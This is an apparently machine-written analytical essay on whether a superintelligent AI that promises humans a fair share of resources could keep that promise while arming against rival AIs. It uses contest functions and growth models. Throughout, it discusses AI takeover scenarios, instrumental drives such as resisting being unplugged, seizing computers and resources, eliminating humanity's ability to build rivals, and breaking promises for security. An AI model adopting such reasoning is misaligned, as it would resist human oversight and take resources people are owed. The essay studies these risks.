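# Can an AI Keep a Promise to Leave Humans a Fair Share While Defending Itself Against Rivals?

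## The promise of a fair share and the argument that rivals undermine it

Writers on advanced AI have long asked what would happen to people if far more capable machines came to control most of the economy. One hopeful answer is a fair-share promise, in which a powerful AI commits to leaving humans a stated part of the available matter, energy and computing power. Rivals could undermine this promise, because an AI that made it sincerely may later need those resources to hold off other AIs that made no such promise.

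Suppose two AIs are expanding into the solar system. One has promised humans a tenth of the solar system's resources and intends to keep the promise. The other has made no promises and uses whatever it can reach. If each could control half the resources, the humans' tenth would come entirely out of the first AI's half, leaving it with 40% against its rival's 50%. If the two fight, or bargain under the threat of a fight, the first AI will be weaker than it would have been without the promise. Both it and the humans can work this out in advance, so the humans must decide how much to rely on the promise.

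The first AI in this example is a cooperative AI, meaning that it is highly capable, wants to keep its agreement with humans, and would do so if it were safe from rivals. The human share is the resources its promise covers, and h is that share as a fraction of what the AI could otherwise use. The AI promised a tenth of the whole, but h is a fifth here because the human share comes only from this AI's resources and not from its rival's. Without a rival, h would be a tenth.

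### Superintelligence and the resources at issue

Both AIs in the example are superintelligences. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) starts from artificial general intelligence, which would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence would be far more capable than that, perhaps as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. There is no agreed test for it. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, uses the term for AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way", according to Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*. Sanders and Casar, two American legislators, set a much lower threshold in their September 2026 bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which counts any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks or is able to plan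 and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

The argument about rivals depends little on the exact threshold, but it does require that the AI can run and defend an industrial economy without human help. If the AI needed that help, humans could easily enforce the promise by refusing to work.

The promise is about matter, energy and computing power rather than money, for a reason Vladimir Nesov gives in the 2025 essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*. A superintelligence would eventually know how to make almost anything that physics allows, so skill and technology would stop being scarce. Matter would stay scarce because the speed of light and the expansion of the universe limit how much of it anyone can ever reach, and a given quantity of matter supports only so much computation. An AI would not need strange or hostile goals to want these resources. *The three main doctrines on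 the future of AI* (2025), a survey of opinion, records the view that most goals a superintelligence might pursue would require abundant material resources, including energy and computing infrastructure.

The three resources can also be converted into one another. Energy runs computers, computers design machines, and machines turn rock into more energy collectors or into weapons. This makes a reserve set aside for humans tempting to use in an emergency. At present, companies and states, not AI systems, acquire these resources, and the race that Rendall and colleagues describe is between the United States and China.

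### Three forms of promise

A promise of a fair share can mean at least three things, and they fare very differently once a rival appears.

The smallest fair share is a survival floor, which means humans get what they need to live, such as sunlight, food and a habitable Earth, in kind and without interruption. It has to come in kind because financial assets can't substitute for these things, and without interruption because most people would die in a year of darkness, however generous the compensation afterward. Nesov thinks that a superintelligence with even a slight regard for people could give them excellent lives on relatively few resources. In the essay's terms, this outcome is still "permanent disempowerment", because people would never have the matter and computation to grow into equals of the AIs in charge.

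Under a more ambitious promise, the AI would leave a fixed fraction of resources untouched, such as a tenth of the asteroids and a tenth of the sunlight, for humans to use when and as they please. People can check by looking whether the AI is keeping such a promise. But the promise must specify which matter the fraction covers. HyperPhysics' *Sun*, a page on a physics reference site at Georgia State University, puts over 99.8% of the solar system's mass in the Sun, so a tenth of all the matter is around 33,000 Earth masses, while a tenth of the matter outside the Sun is less than 70. The AI also gets no use from whatever it leaves untouched in the meantime, and neither do humans unless they can exploit it quickly.

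Finally, the AI could use everything now and owe humans a tenth of what it has later, much as a company owes its shareholders. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes a similar world. Machines replace human labour and capital earns all the income. Humans who own capital grow very rich, and the others may live on a small fraction of that wealth through charity or redistribution. This scenario assumes strong protection of property rights. No court could enforce those rights against a superintelligence, so the humans' claim is worth only what the AI is later willing and able to pay.

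A cooperative AI under threat can promise humans a share of future wealth and keep using all its resources until payment is due. If it instead leaves a fraction of those resources untouched, it gives up the use of that fraction from the start. Humans still have good reason to want the untouched fraction, because it gives them possession as well as wealth and they do not have to trust anyone's accounts.

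### Why sharing looks cheap when there is no rival

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, makes the fullest case that a fair division requires little sacrifice in his talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), which he revisited in a 2024 essay of the same title. ("Paretotopian" comes from "Pareto improvement", economists' term for a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off.) He argues that people, companies and states have little reason to fight over a total that AI is about to make a thousand times larger. His argument is about these groups rather than AIs that have made promises.

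The answer rests on diminishing returns. Drexler measures how much a party values its resources Q by their logarithm, U = ln(Q). On this scale a doubling is always worth the same 0.69, whether it takes someone from $100,000 to $200,000 or from $100 million to $200 million. Now let two parties start with half each of a total of 1, and let the total grow. They can split the new total evenly, or one of them can take 90% of it. The gains in utility, compared with where each began, are these:

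| New total | Even split, gain to each | 90% grab, gain to the grabber | 90% grab, gain to the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.99 | −1.20 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 7.50 | 5.30 |

When the total grows by only half, a party that grabs 90% instead of 50% more than doubles its logarithmic gain and leaves the other much worse off than at the start. People fight over stakes like that. After a thousandfold expansion, the same grab adds ln(0.9/0.5) = ln(1.8), or about 0.59, to the 6.9 that comes from the expansion itself. That is less than a tenth extra, and even the party left with 10% has 200 times what it had before.

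Drexler adds that greed brings risk, and on these numbers very little risk is enough to make the grab worse than an even split. If a failed attempt leaves the grabber with only its original holding, the attempt has to succeed more than 92% of the time to beat an even split. If failure can mean losing everything, the logarithm goes to minus infinity, so the attempt is worthwhile only if success is certain.

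By the same calculation, an AI would lose little by leaving humans a tenth. If it keeps 90% of the enlarged total instead of all of it, it gives up ln(1/0.9), about 0.11, out of a gain of 6.9. The humans' tenth is still a hundred times everything there was to share before the expansion.

How reassuring this argument is depends heavily on the assumption of logarithmic utility. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible values the second half of the solar system exactly as much as the first, so giving up a tenth of the resources means losing a tenth of the value. Even with logarithmic utility, the step from an even split to 90% is worth 0.59 in both rows of the table. It is no smaller in a rich world and only looks small next to the 6.9 gained from the thousandfold expansion. Drexler concedes this in a note to the 2024 essay, and says that the argument is about a decision-maker who chooses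 once, before the expansion. But a promise also has to hold afterwards, when an AI that already has its thousandfold gains may reconsider the human share every year. Each time, it could still gain utility by taking more, and it would no longer be weighing that gain against the much larger one from expansion.

Others reach the same conclusion about cheapness by plain physics, at least for the survival floor. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of area πr², and by the time sunlight has travelled the distance d to Earth it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth therefore catches a fraction r²/4d² of it. With the diameter and orbit that HyperPhysics lists, the fraction comes to about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion. The Sun puts out 3.85 × 10²⁶ watts, so Earth receives around 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts. Human bodies need far less than that. At roughly 100 watts each, eight billion people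 run on 800 gigawatts, about one part in 220,000 of the sunlight that reaches the planet. (Growing their food takes a good deal more, since crops store only a little of the light that falls on them.)

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt considers a scenario in which misaligned AIs have already seized power. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people physically alive would probably slow the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Keeping people only as software copies of their brains might take a trillionth. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and speculative, but these guesses would have to be far too low before human survival took a significant share of the AIs' resources.

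Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI would not spare humans merely because doing so would take few of its resources. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, and its online supplement responds to such calculations under the title *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* Keeping a pile of forty-one stones in the house would take almost no effort, but nobody does it, and most people do not spare the sugar that would keep the nearest anthill fed. Likewise, they argue, an AI would leave humans their 800 gigawatts only if it cared about the result more than about anything else it could do with that power.

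Yudkowsky and Soares also dispute that an AI would spare Earth by default. The AI starts out on Earth, where the oceans would make a convenient coolant for its computers, and holding back would delay it while distant galaxies move permanently out of reach. If it later surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, it would have to keep a gap in them that follows Earth around its orbit, which is awkward because collectors closer to the Sun naturally orbit faster than Earth does. It would also have to aim the collectors' waste heat away from the planet. Yudkowsky and Soares think all this is probably possible but would take deliberate effort.

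The reply seems right as an answer to people who expect an indifferent AI to leave Earth alone because the solar system is big. It has much less force against a cooperative AI, which by definition has the motive that Yudkowsky and Soares think will be missing. An AI that does care about humans is more likely to spare Earth if doing so takes only a small part of its resources.

The calculations above compare the human share with what else the AI could enjoy or build with those resources, but they leave out what a rival might do in the meantime. Greenblatt flags rivalry as an exception, because a small wish to keep humans alive may not be enough if several AIs are competing in a massive industrial race, cannot coordinate, and would each lose a substantial fraction of their resources by sparing people. That condition is hard to meet once industry has spread through the solar system, but much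 easier to meet at the beginning, when the rivals' factories and the humans' farms are all on Earth.

The physical calculations are also about the floor, and a fair share is much larger. A tenth of the Sun's output is about 220 million times the sunlight that falls on Earth. We therefore can't infer that a fair share would take few resources just because the floor does.

### The argument in numbered premises

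No single author appears to have set out the case against the promise from beginning to end. Its pieces lie scattered across work on AI, the economics of conflict and international relations. Put together, they run as follows:

1. The AI means its promise. It wants humans to have their share and would leave it to them if it were safe.
2. Rivals exist, and at least one of them has made no such promise.
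3. The AI's safety depends on its resources relative to those of its rivals, and not on how much it has in absolute terms.
4. The human share is usable for defence. The same sunlight, metal and computing power could run factories, sensors or weapons.
5. So keeping the promise costs the AI some of its safety, and a larger share costs more.
6. Humans foresee this, and they discount the promise from the day the AI makes it.

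The abundance argument has little force against the third premise because that premise concerns relative resources. Growth makes wants easier to satisfy, but it doesn't close a relative gap. In the opening example, the promise left the cooperative AI with 40 parts against 50. A thousandfold expansion turns that into 40,000 against 50,000, which leaves the AI at the same relative disadvantage. Rendall and colleagues have the same worry about states. They cite Drexler for the hope that scarcity might largely disappear as a source of conflict, but warn that fast and uneven growth could leave each side afraid of being overtaken. Drexler asserts in a single line that defence can be stable despite unequal resources. If he is right, the third premise is false and the argument that rivals undermine the promise fails.

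Rivalry also affects who gets resources in the first place. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out that an industrial explosion, a burst of very fast growth in automated production, could reward whoever is most willing to grab newly valuable resources first. An AI that leaves a tenth of them alone to keep a promise is to that extent less willing to grab them, so it could lose out to rivals that don't hold back.

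Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that rivalry between AIs can protect humans. Thompson's superintelligence gives no weight to human welfare and is too strong for humans to punish, but its income comes from what they produce, and they can move to a competitor. If it takes too much, people leave and its future income falls. Competition therefore creates a "market for theft" that limits how much each AI takes. The logic is sound where it applies, and economists have long used it to explain why governments that compete for residents treat them better. But it requires that the AI want human output and that people can take what it values with them when they leave. They could not take a tenth of the asteroid belt. If the AI can do everything humans do better than they can, it stands to gain mostly the matter and energy set aside for them, which their freedom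 to leave does not protect.

The argument can fail at several points, and each calls for a different kind of evidence. The first premise needs examining first, because even an AI that sincerely wants only a limited thing may end up with an open-ended demand for resources once it tries to secure that thing. The next question is how fast a rival grows while the human share lies idle, since that determines whether the rival in the second premise is a nuisance or a mortal danger. Whether safety depends on relative resources, and how much safety the AI loses in the fifth premise, are both questions about arms races and deterrence.

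Under the fourth premise, the AI might use the human share for defence while the danger lasts and repay it afterwards. Humans would then have a claim on future wealth instead of an untouched fraction. Whether they would accept this depends on the last premise. That premise is a case of what political scientists call the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later be able to break it and gain by doing so. Past treaties and simulated conflicts between AI agents offer some evidence on how often this happens. An AI might try to prevent it through agreements and guarantees.

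## How a limited aim turns into an open-ended demand for resources

The cooperative AI in the opening example wants to keep its promise, and it presumably has some goals of its own, which may require few resources. It has no wish to own the solar system. Why it might want the human share anyway depends on what more resources are good for once an agent has enough to achieve its goals.

Most writers start from instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate goals because these help with almost any final goal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) restates a 2008 argument using the example of a robot that wants only to win chess games against good players. The robot can't win games if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. It needs computing power to run its algorithms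 and money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. Omohundro calls such tendencies drives, and expects an agent to act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them, which in a cooperative AI has to be the promise to humans.

The name comes from Nick Bostrom, who extended the thesis to very modest goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) writes that an agent that wanted just 32 paperclips could use spare resources to check that it had really made 32, and then to check again. Each check adds less than the one before, but a tiny benefit is still worth having if the resources have no better use. Bostrom repeats the argument in his 2014 book. *Superintelligence 12*, another part of the reading guide to that book, illustrates the argument with an agent that wants only ten paperclips.

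The paperclip argument works only if the agent can take more resources without losing anything it cares about. A cooperative AI cares about the human share, so it would rather leave that share alone than use it to count its paperclips for the hundredth time. Bostrom's example of an AI that cares only about its home planet is harder to dismiss. Such an AI could still gather matter from the rest of the cosmos to build ever stronger defences around the planet. If an AI has someone to defend against, stronger defences may be worth far more to it than another recount.

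Researchers still dispute how widely instrumental convergence holds. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves that in a range of decision problems, most of the goals an agent could have are best served by staying alive and keeping options open. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that an agent with randomly chosen desires is biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its present desires, but is no more likely than not to seek resources. They disagree about what to expect from an AI whose goals we know nothing about. The case against the fair-share promise needs a much weaker claim, because it concerns an AI whose goals we have stipulated and a rival that could stop it from achieving them.

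### Consumption and security

Omohundro lists self-protection and resource acquisition as separate drives. An AI can want resources for consumption, to use directly for its goal. It can also want them for security, to keep others from defeating or coercing it. Taking resources for security is defensive acquisition.

Some AIs may need very little for consumption, and two proposals for keeping the peace with AIs build on this. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, suggests that if we can't make AIs robustly safe, we might still make ones whose demands take few resources to satisfy, so that they have less to gain from attacking us. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends that developers consider granting an AI's unintended wishes when doing so takes little, because refusing can turn an AI that would have cooperated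 into an adversary. Both proposals reduce an AI's reasons to fight humans, but they do much less to reduce its need to defend itself against another AI, which may attack however satisfied the first one is.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a complex AI would be satisfied at all. In the online supplement to their book, under the title *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, they observe that a person soon has enough oxygen but may never finish making the world better, and that someone with both wants is, taken as a whole, insatiable. One open-ended preference among many modest ones is enough. That is a good reason to doubt that developers will get an AI with limited wants by accident. But suppose they do get one. Its demand for resources can still be open-ended, as a small formula makes clear:

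U = v(c) × p(m)

Here U is how well the AI expects to do, c is the resources it uses for its own goal, and v(c) is the value it gets from them. That value rises with c until the AI has enough, then stops rising. m is the resources it puts into defence, and p(m) is its chance of surviving any conflict. The formula multiplies p(m) by v(c) because the AI gets nothing if a rival destroys it, even if it had enough resources for its goal.

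Under Omohundro's "resource balance principle", a rational agent moves resources between uses until one more unit would add the same benefit in each. Once the AI has enough for its goal, another unit of consumption adds nothing, while another unit of defence still raises p a little, so everything left over goes into defence. If its goal takes 0.1% of what it controls, the other 99.9% goes to security. An AI that always valued more consumption would put a smaller share of its resources into defence, so a limited goal does not prevent an arms build-up.

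### How much safety the human share costs

The formula does not yet tell us how fast p rises with m. Economists who study wars, lawsuits and lobbying answer such questions with a contest function, a formula that turns two sides' resources into each side's chance of winning. The commonest one is

p = mᵏ / (mᵏ + rᵏ)

where p is the AI's chance of winning, m is the resources it commits to the conflict, r is the resources its rival commits, and k is the decisiveness of the conflict. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, describe contests with a low k as noisy. As k approaches zero the result becomes a lottery that ignores effort, and as k grows without limit the side with more resources always wins. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, notes that the standard equations for military combat, named after Frederick Lanchester, are this extreme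 case, in which the larger force is certain of victory.

Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, derives the formula from general properties that a contest might have. The key one is that the outcome between any two parties depends only on their own efforts. Another is that only the ratio of resources matters, so doubling both sides' resources changes nobody's chances. This last property is the mathematical version of the third premise, that safety depends on relative resources.

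As an illustration, suppose that two equally matched AIs each control resources of 1. The rival uses all of them, so r = 1. The cooperative AI leaves a fraction h for humans and puts the rest into defence, so m = 1 − h. (What it consumes itself is too small to matter.) Its chances of winning are then:

| Human share h | Chance of winning, k = 1 | Chance of winning, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
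| 1% | 0.497 | 0.487 |
| 10% | 0.474 | 0.371 |
| 20% | 0.444 | 0.247 |
| 50% | 0.333 | 0.030 |

The 20% row is the opening example, in which the AI has 40 parts against its rival's 50. Keeping the promise lowers the AI's chance of winning by less than six percentage points in a noisy conflict and by half in a decisive one.

For small shares, the loss is close to k × h / 4. The sunlight that falls on Earth is about one part in a billion of what an AI with half the Sun's output would control, so leaving it alone lowers the AI's chances by about a billionth when k = 5. That is too small a loss to justify breaking a promise, so the survival floor barely reduces the AI's safety unless k is extremely large or the conflict begins while the AIs' industry is still on Earth. But an AI that kept a promise of half the resources would almost certainly lose a decisive conflict.

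Whether a sincere AI would keep a promise that made it less safe depends on how much it values keeping the promise. Suppose it values success at its own goal at 1 and keeping the promise at an additional w, and gets neither if it loses. If it breaks the promise, it has an even chance of winning and getting 1. If it keeps the promise, it has a chance p of winning and getting 1 + w. It does better to keep the promise if w is at least ((1 − h)⁻ᵏ − 1)/2. With a tenth set aside, w has to be about 0.06 when k = 1 and 0.35 when k = 5. In the opening example with k = 5, w has to be slightly over 1, so the AI must care slightly more about its promise than about everything else it wants. With half set aside and k still 5, it must care over 15 times as much. Establishing that the AI is sincere therefore doesn't settle whether it will keep the promise, because sincerity comes in degrees and the required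 degree rises steeply with h and k.

A more general result supports the same conclusion. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models an agent in a universe of separate regions, where resources from one region can be used to improve another. It proves that the agent will exploit a region it cares about if the resources would let it gain more elsewhere than the most it could lose in that region. The paper mentions defence systems as one use for matter. It also acknowledges that the model handles other powerful agents only by assuming that the agent can somehow predict what they will do. The contest function fills part of that gap by quantifying the gain.

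Their paper has a second warning for anyone relying on an AI's goodwill. In a toy version of the model, each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many ones as possible. It can burn one bit for the energy to change another. Even when it cares about the region where humans live, it turns the bits there into ones or burns them rather than leaving them alone. An AI could care a great deal about humans in this sense and still take over their share to run it better. To keep the promise, it has to value leaving the share under human control.

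Humans also have reason to keep the share modest, because a larger one lowers the AI's chance of winning. If the rival would leave them nothing, their expected share is the promised share h multiplied by that chance. With k = 5, a promised tenth is worth 3.7% of the AI's resources on average, and a promised half is worth only 1.5%. The best share to ask for is about 21%, rising to 59% in a noisier conflict with k = 1. These figures assume that people value a small chance of great wealth as much as a certain, modest amount with the same average value. People who cared mostly about surviving would ask for less.

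### An AI that is afraid of its own weapons

So far the AI has turned resources into power without difficulty. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2018) asks what happens when it must first acquire the means of taking things. Gans starts from a "jungle economy" with no property rights, where anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. Humans range in strength from 0 to 1, and the AI, which wants to make paperclips, starts at 0. Reaching strength s takes c(s) in resources, and the AI then takes everything owned by people weaker than s.

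The AI keeps arming as long as the next-strongest person owns more than the extra strength needed to rob them would cost. Suppose everyone owns the same amount and the total is 1. If strength s costs s²/4, each step brings in more than it costs, and the AI ends up taking everything. If it costs s², the AI stops halfway, because robbing the stronger half would cost more than it brought in. The AI must also pay for each step out of what it has already taken, so it has to start with the weakest people and be able to rob them at no cost. Gans notes that an AI that wanted less than the total would leave some of it untaken.

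Gans also assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI specialised in doing so. The paperclip AI then faces the same problem as the humans who built it. The specialist would be stronger than its maker and would want power rather than paperclips, so it would keep the resources for itself. The paperclip AI foresees this and never switches it on. It therefore remains unable to seize resources, has to trade for them, and leaves humans no worse off. It can still use research AIs, since these don't gain power over it.

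Gans doubts that a superintelligence could safely build a loyal specialist whose goal was to hand over its winnings. The specialist could never be sure that its job was finished, and switching itself off would be irreversible, so it might go on accumulating power just in case. This is the paperclip-counting argument again, but here it favours humans because it gives the superintelligence a reason not to build the specialist. Gans concedes that this restraint depends on the assumption about specialists. If one AI can grow more powerful while keeping its original goals, the restraint disappears. Whether an AI can do this is an open question. Developers today train more capable models without being sure that the goals carry over, so the fear that Gans describes is reasonable for an AI in their position.

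The model starts with only one AI, which limits what it can tell us about rivals. An AI with no enemies loses little by refusing to build a dangerous weapon, but an AI with a rival that will probably defeat it may lose a lot. If it has a 3% chance of winning without the specialist and would certainly win with a loyal one, building the specialist is the better bet whenever the chance that it stays loyal exceeds 3%. Gans might answer that the rival would fear specialists too. But the result covers only AIs that do not already seek power, and it does not rule out a government or a company building a power-seeking AI directly. Once one of them does, other AIs have a reason to build specialists despite their fear.

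### Humans as a source of new rivals

Humans could use their share to build another superintelligence, rather than leaving it idle as the argument has assumed. The AI would then have helped create a new rival by leaving them those resources. Bostrom remarks in a note to the 2012 paper that human beings might be threats as well as physical resources. In *Instrumental Convergence*, another part of the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI would want either to permanently remove humanity's ability to create competing AIs or to reach a position so strong that no later superintelligence could threaten it.

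People who have just built one superintelligence know how to build a second. Humans alone may be no match for the first AI, but a second one could be a rival. An AI that is indifferent to people may prefer to get rid of them, because that could be easier than protecting every factory and computer against whatever they build next.

A cooperative AI wouldn't kill people to save itself trouble, but it would still have to worry about what they did with their share. The contest function suggests that the share would be more dangerous in the hands of the existing rival than in those of a newcomer fighting alone. Including a newcomer means adding its resources, raised to the power k, to the denominator. With h = 10% and k = 5, a newcomer that used the whole human share would hardly change the AI's 37% chance of winning, since 0.1⁵ is only 0.00001. If the existing rival captured or bought the share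 instead, it would have 1.1 against the AI's 0.9, and the AI's chance would fall to 27%. The formula leaves out invention, though, and a small newcomer with a better design could be more dangerous than its resources suggest.

Whether humans could build a rival also depends on which resources they keep. Sunlight on fields and a habitable Earth would help them little in building a superintelligence, whereas a tenth of all computing power would help a great deal. The cooperative AI could let humans use their share for anything except building or arming rivals, but it would then need to inspect what they were doing. That seems a reasonable bargain, but people who accepted it could no longer use their share as they pleased, and the AI would decide what counts as a rival.

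### Where the demand could stop

The step from resources to security is the weakest part of the argument, since more resources may not make the AI much safer. Jia and colleagues describe versions of the contest function in which one side uses its resources more effectively. With k = 5, an AI that has set aside a tenth gets back to even odds if its mᵏ counts 1.7 times as heavily as its rival's, which better designs or an advantage for defenders could achieve. An AI that has set aside half would need a factor of 32.

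They also describe contests that can end in a draw, which makes a large difference to an AI that only wants to survive. Suppose two equal AIs each have a 10% chance of defeating the other, with stalemate the rest of the time. The cooperative AI then survives 90% of the time. Under Jia and colleagues' formula for draws, leaving half its resources to humans lowers this only to 89%, even with k = 5. In the table above, the same AI has a 3% chance of survival. Almost all of the drop in survival that the table attributes to the promise therefore comes from assuming that one side must win.

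Hirshleifer raises a related doubt about whether defeat means losing everything, because the p in the formula can also stand for each side's share of the prize. An AI with 3% of the Sun's output would still have over 60 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth, which is plenty for modest wants and for the humans' survival floor. If conflicts between AIs end in partition, an AI that is easily satisfied can do badly in them and still have enough.

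Hirshleifer prefers a formula based on the difference between the two sides' resources, p = 1/(1 + eᵏ⁽ʳ⁻ᵐ⁾), where e is about 2.718 and k is on a different scale. It suits conflicts with refuges, poor information and tired victors, and even a side that commits nothing keeps some chance of winning. If k is low enough, the difference formula allows two unarmed parties to stay unarmed, which the ratio formula never does because the smallest weapon would raise its owner's chance from 50% to certainty. But the difference formula undercuts the hope that abundance would help, because growth would make the AI's promise much more dangerous to keep even if its relative position stayed the same. At k = 0.04, a value from Hirshleifer's examples, a side with 40 units against 50 has a 40% chance of winning. If both sides grow tenfold, to 400 against 500, its chance drops below 2%.

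Nobody knows which formula would describe a war between superintelligences, or what k would be. The table shows how the disadvantage of keeping a promise varies with the kind of conflict, but an AI can't use it to predict how large its own disadvantage will be.

It also assumes that an equal rival certainly exists. If the chance of that is only 1%, leaving half the resources to humans reduces the AI's safety by about half a percentage point when k = 5, compared with 47 points when the rival is certain. A cautious AI could still worry about rivals it hasn't detected or that don't exist yet. Bostrom concedes that such uncertainty complicates the case for convergence in ways that nobody fully understands.

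A dominant AI is in less danger, though how much less depends on k. Suppose the rival has a tenth of the AI's resources, so that r = 0.1, and the AI leaves half of its own to humans. With k = 5 it still wins more than 99.9% of the time. With k = 1 its chance is 83%, compared with 91% if it had kept everything. When conflict is decisive (high k), a generous promise is very dangerous for an AI with an equal rival but barely lowers the chance of winning for one that is far ahead. When conflict is noisy (low k), even a dominant AI is never quite safe, and its demand for resources falls only slowly as its lead grows. An AI that is far ahead when it makes its promise may also lose that lead, because leaving resources idle slows its growth relative to a rival that uses everything it can reach.

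## How rival growth changes the cost of leaving resources unused

The contest function compares two AIs' resources at a single moment, but an AI may have to fight decades after it makes its promise. By then, the resource gap the promise created could have stayed the same, widened or closed, depending on how the two economies grow and what the AI leaves unused.

Under exponential growth, an economy expands by the same percentage each year, whatever its size. If a cooperative AI starts level with its rival and sets aside a tenth of its industry once, at the beginning, it has 90% as much industry as its rival to grow from. If both then double every year, it still has 90% as much a century later.

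The AI does worse if it also sets aside a tenth of everything it builds later, because it then has less to reinvest and grows at nine-tenths of its rival's rate. By the time the rival has grown a thousandfold, the AI has only half as much as the rival. A large lead lets the AI keep setting resources aside for much longer before the rival catches up. If the AI starts with ten times its rival's resources, the rival must grow a hundredfold to catch up when the AI sets aside half of everything new, and ten-billionfold when it sets aside a tenth.

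### When larger economies grow faster

Growth may not stay exponential once AIs can do all the work. A country today can't quickly turn extra output into extra workers, but an economy run by AIs could, by building more computers and robots. More output would then mean more labour, and more labour would mean more output. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that this loop would make growth superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself rises as the economy gets larger. The essay is about countries, and its conclusions are tentative. It models each country's output as

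Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the starting size and t is time. The k here is a growth constant and has nothing to do with decisiveness, the k in the contest function. At any moment the growth rate is k × Y, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. The curve is a hyperbola and reaches infinity at t = 1/(kY₀), so no real economy could follow it to the end.

If the growth constant k is 0.1, and the rival starts at 1.0 and the cooperative AI at 0.9, they initially grow at 10% and 9% per unit of time, so the AI's disadvantage looks small at first. At t = 9 the rival has 10 and the AI has 4.7, so the ratio has fallen from 0.9 to 0.47. At t = 9.9 the rival has 100 and the AI has 8.3, a ratio of 0.08. In a conflict with a decisiveness of 5, the AI's chance of winning would fall from 37% at the start to about 2% at t = 9. A different growth constant would change only how long this takes.

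*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) models a gentler acceleration, in AI software alone. Better software supplies more research labour, but good ideas become harder to find. When AIs do all the research, the growth rate of software quality A is proportional to A raised to the power λ − β, where λ measures how much extra labour helps and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth speeds up only if λ is larger than β. One of the paper's calculations uses an exponent of 0.39, compared with 1 in Forethought's formula. With an exponent of 0.39, software quality has to double about 8.5 times before its growth rate is ten times as high.

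The table compares two AIs under these growth patterns. They start with equal resources, but one then sets some aside, and the table gives that AI's resources as a fraction of its rival's.

| Rival has grown | Exponential, a tenth set aside once | Exponential, a tenth of everything new | Exponent 0.39, a tenth once | Forethought's formula, a tenth once | Forethought's formula, 1% once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
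| tenfold | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| a hundredfold | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| a thousandfold | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Under Forethought's formula, promising less mostly delays when an AI falls behind its rival. An AI that sets aside 1% has half its rival's resources after a hundredfold expansion. If it sets aside a billionth, roughly the survival floor, the rival has to grow a billionfold before the AI falls that far behind.

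The formula also favours a cooperative AI that is ahead. If it starts with 1.0 against a rival's 0.8, it can set aside less than a fifth and still pull away, but if it sets aside even slightly more than that, it falls further and further behind. Accelerating growth therefore makes a modest promise safer for an AI with a clear lead, and much more dangerous for one level with its rival.

How convincing this is depends on how long growth could keep accelerating. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect artificial general intelligence to speed up growth significantly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, since finite systems run into frictions and limits. Nobody knows, though, when these would start to slow AI research.

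Ord (2026) raises a more specific doubt in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. AI systems improve in rounds, and each round takes time because a successor has to be designed and trained. Growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the rounds shrink towards zero fast enough, as they would if the first took two years, the next one year, the next six months and so on. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that rounds could become arbitrarily short. Growth can still be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date, and the gap between the rival and the cooperative AI then widens much more slowly. In one of Ord's examples, the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of the AI's capability. If the rival starts with a capability of 10 and the cooperative AI with 9, the cooperative AI still has 66% of its rival's capability after the rival has grown a thousandfold,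 compared with less than 1% under Forethought's formula.

There is already evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR credited AI with perhaps 80% of the speed-up (CNA, *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*).

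### Trade, dependence and copying

Forethought's formula treats each country as a closed economy. The essay then discusses what happens when countries trade, depend on each other's products and copy each other's technology.

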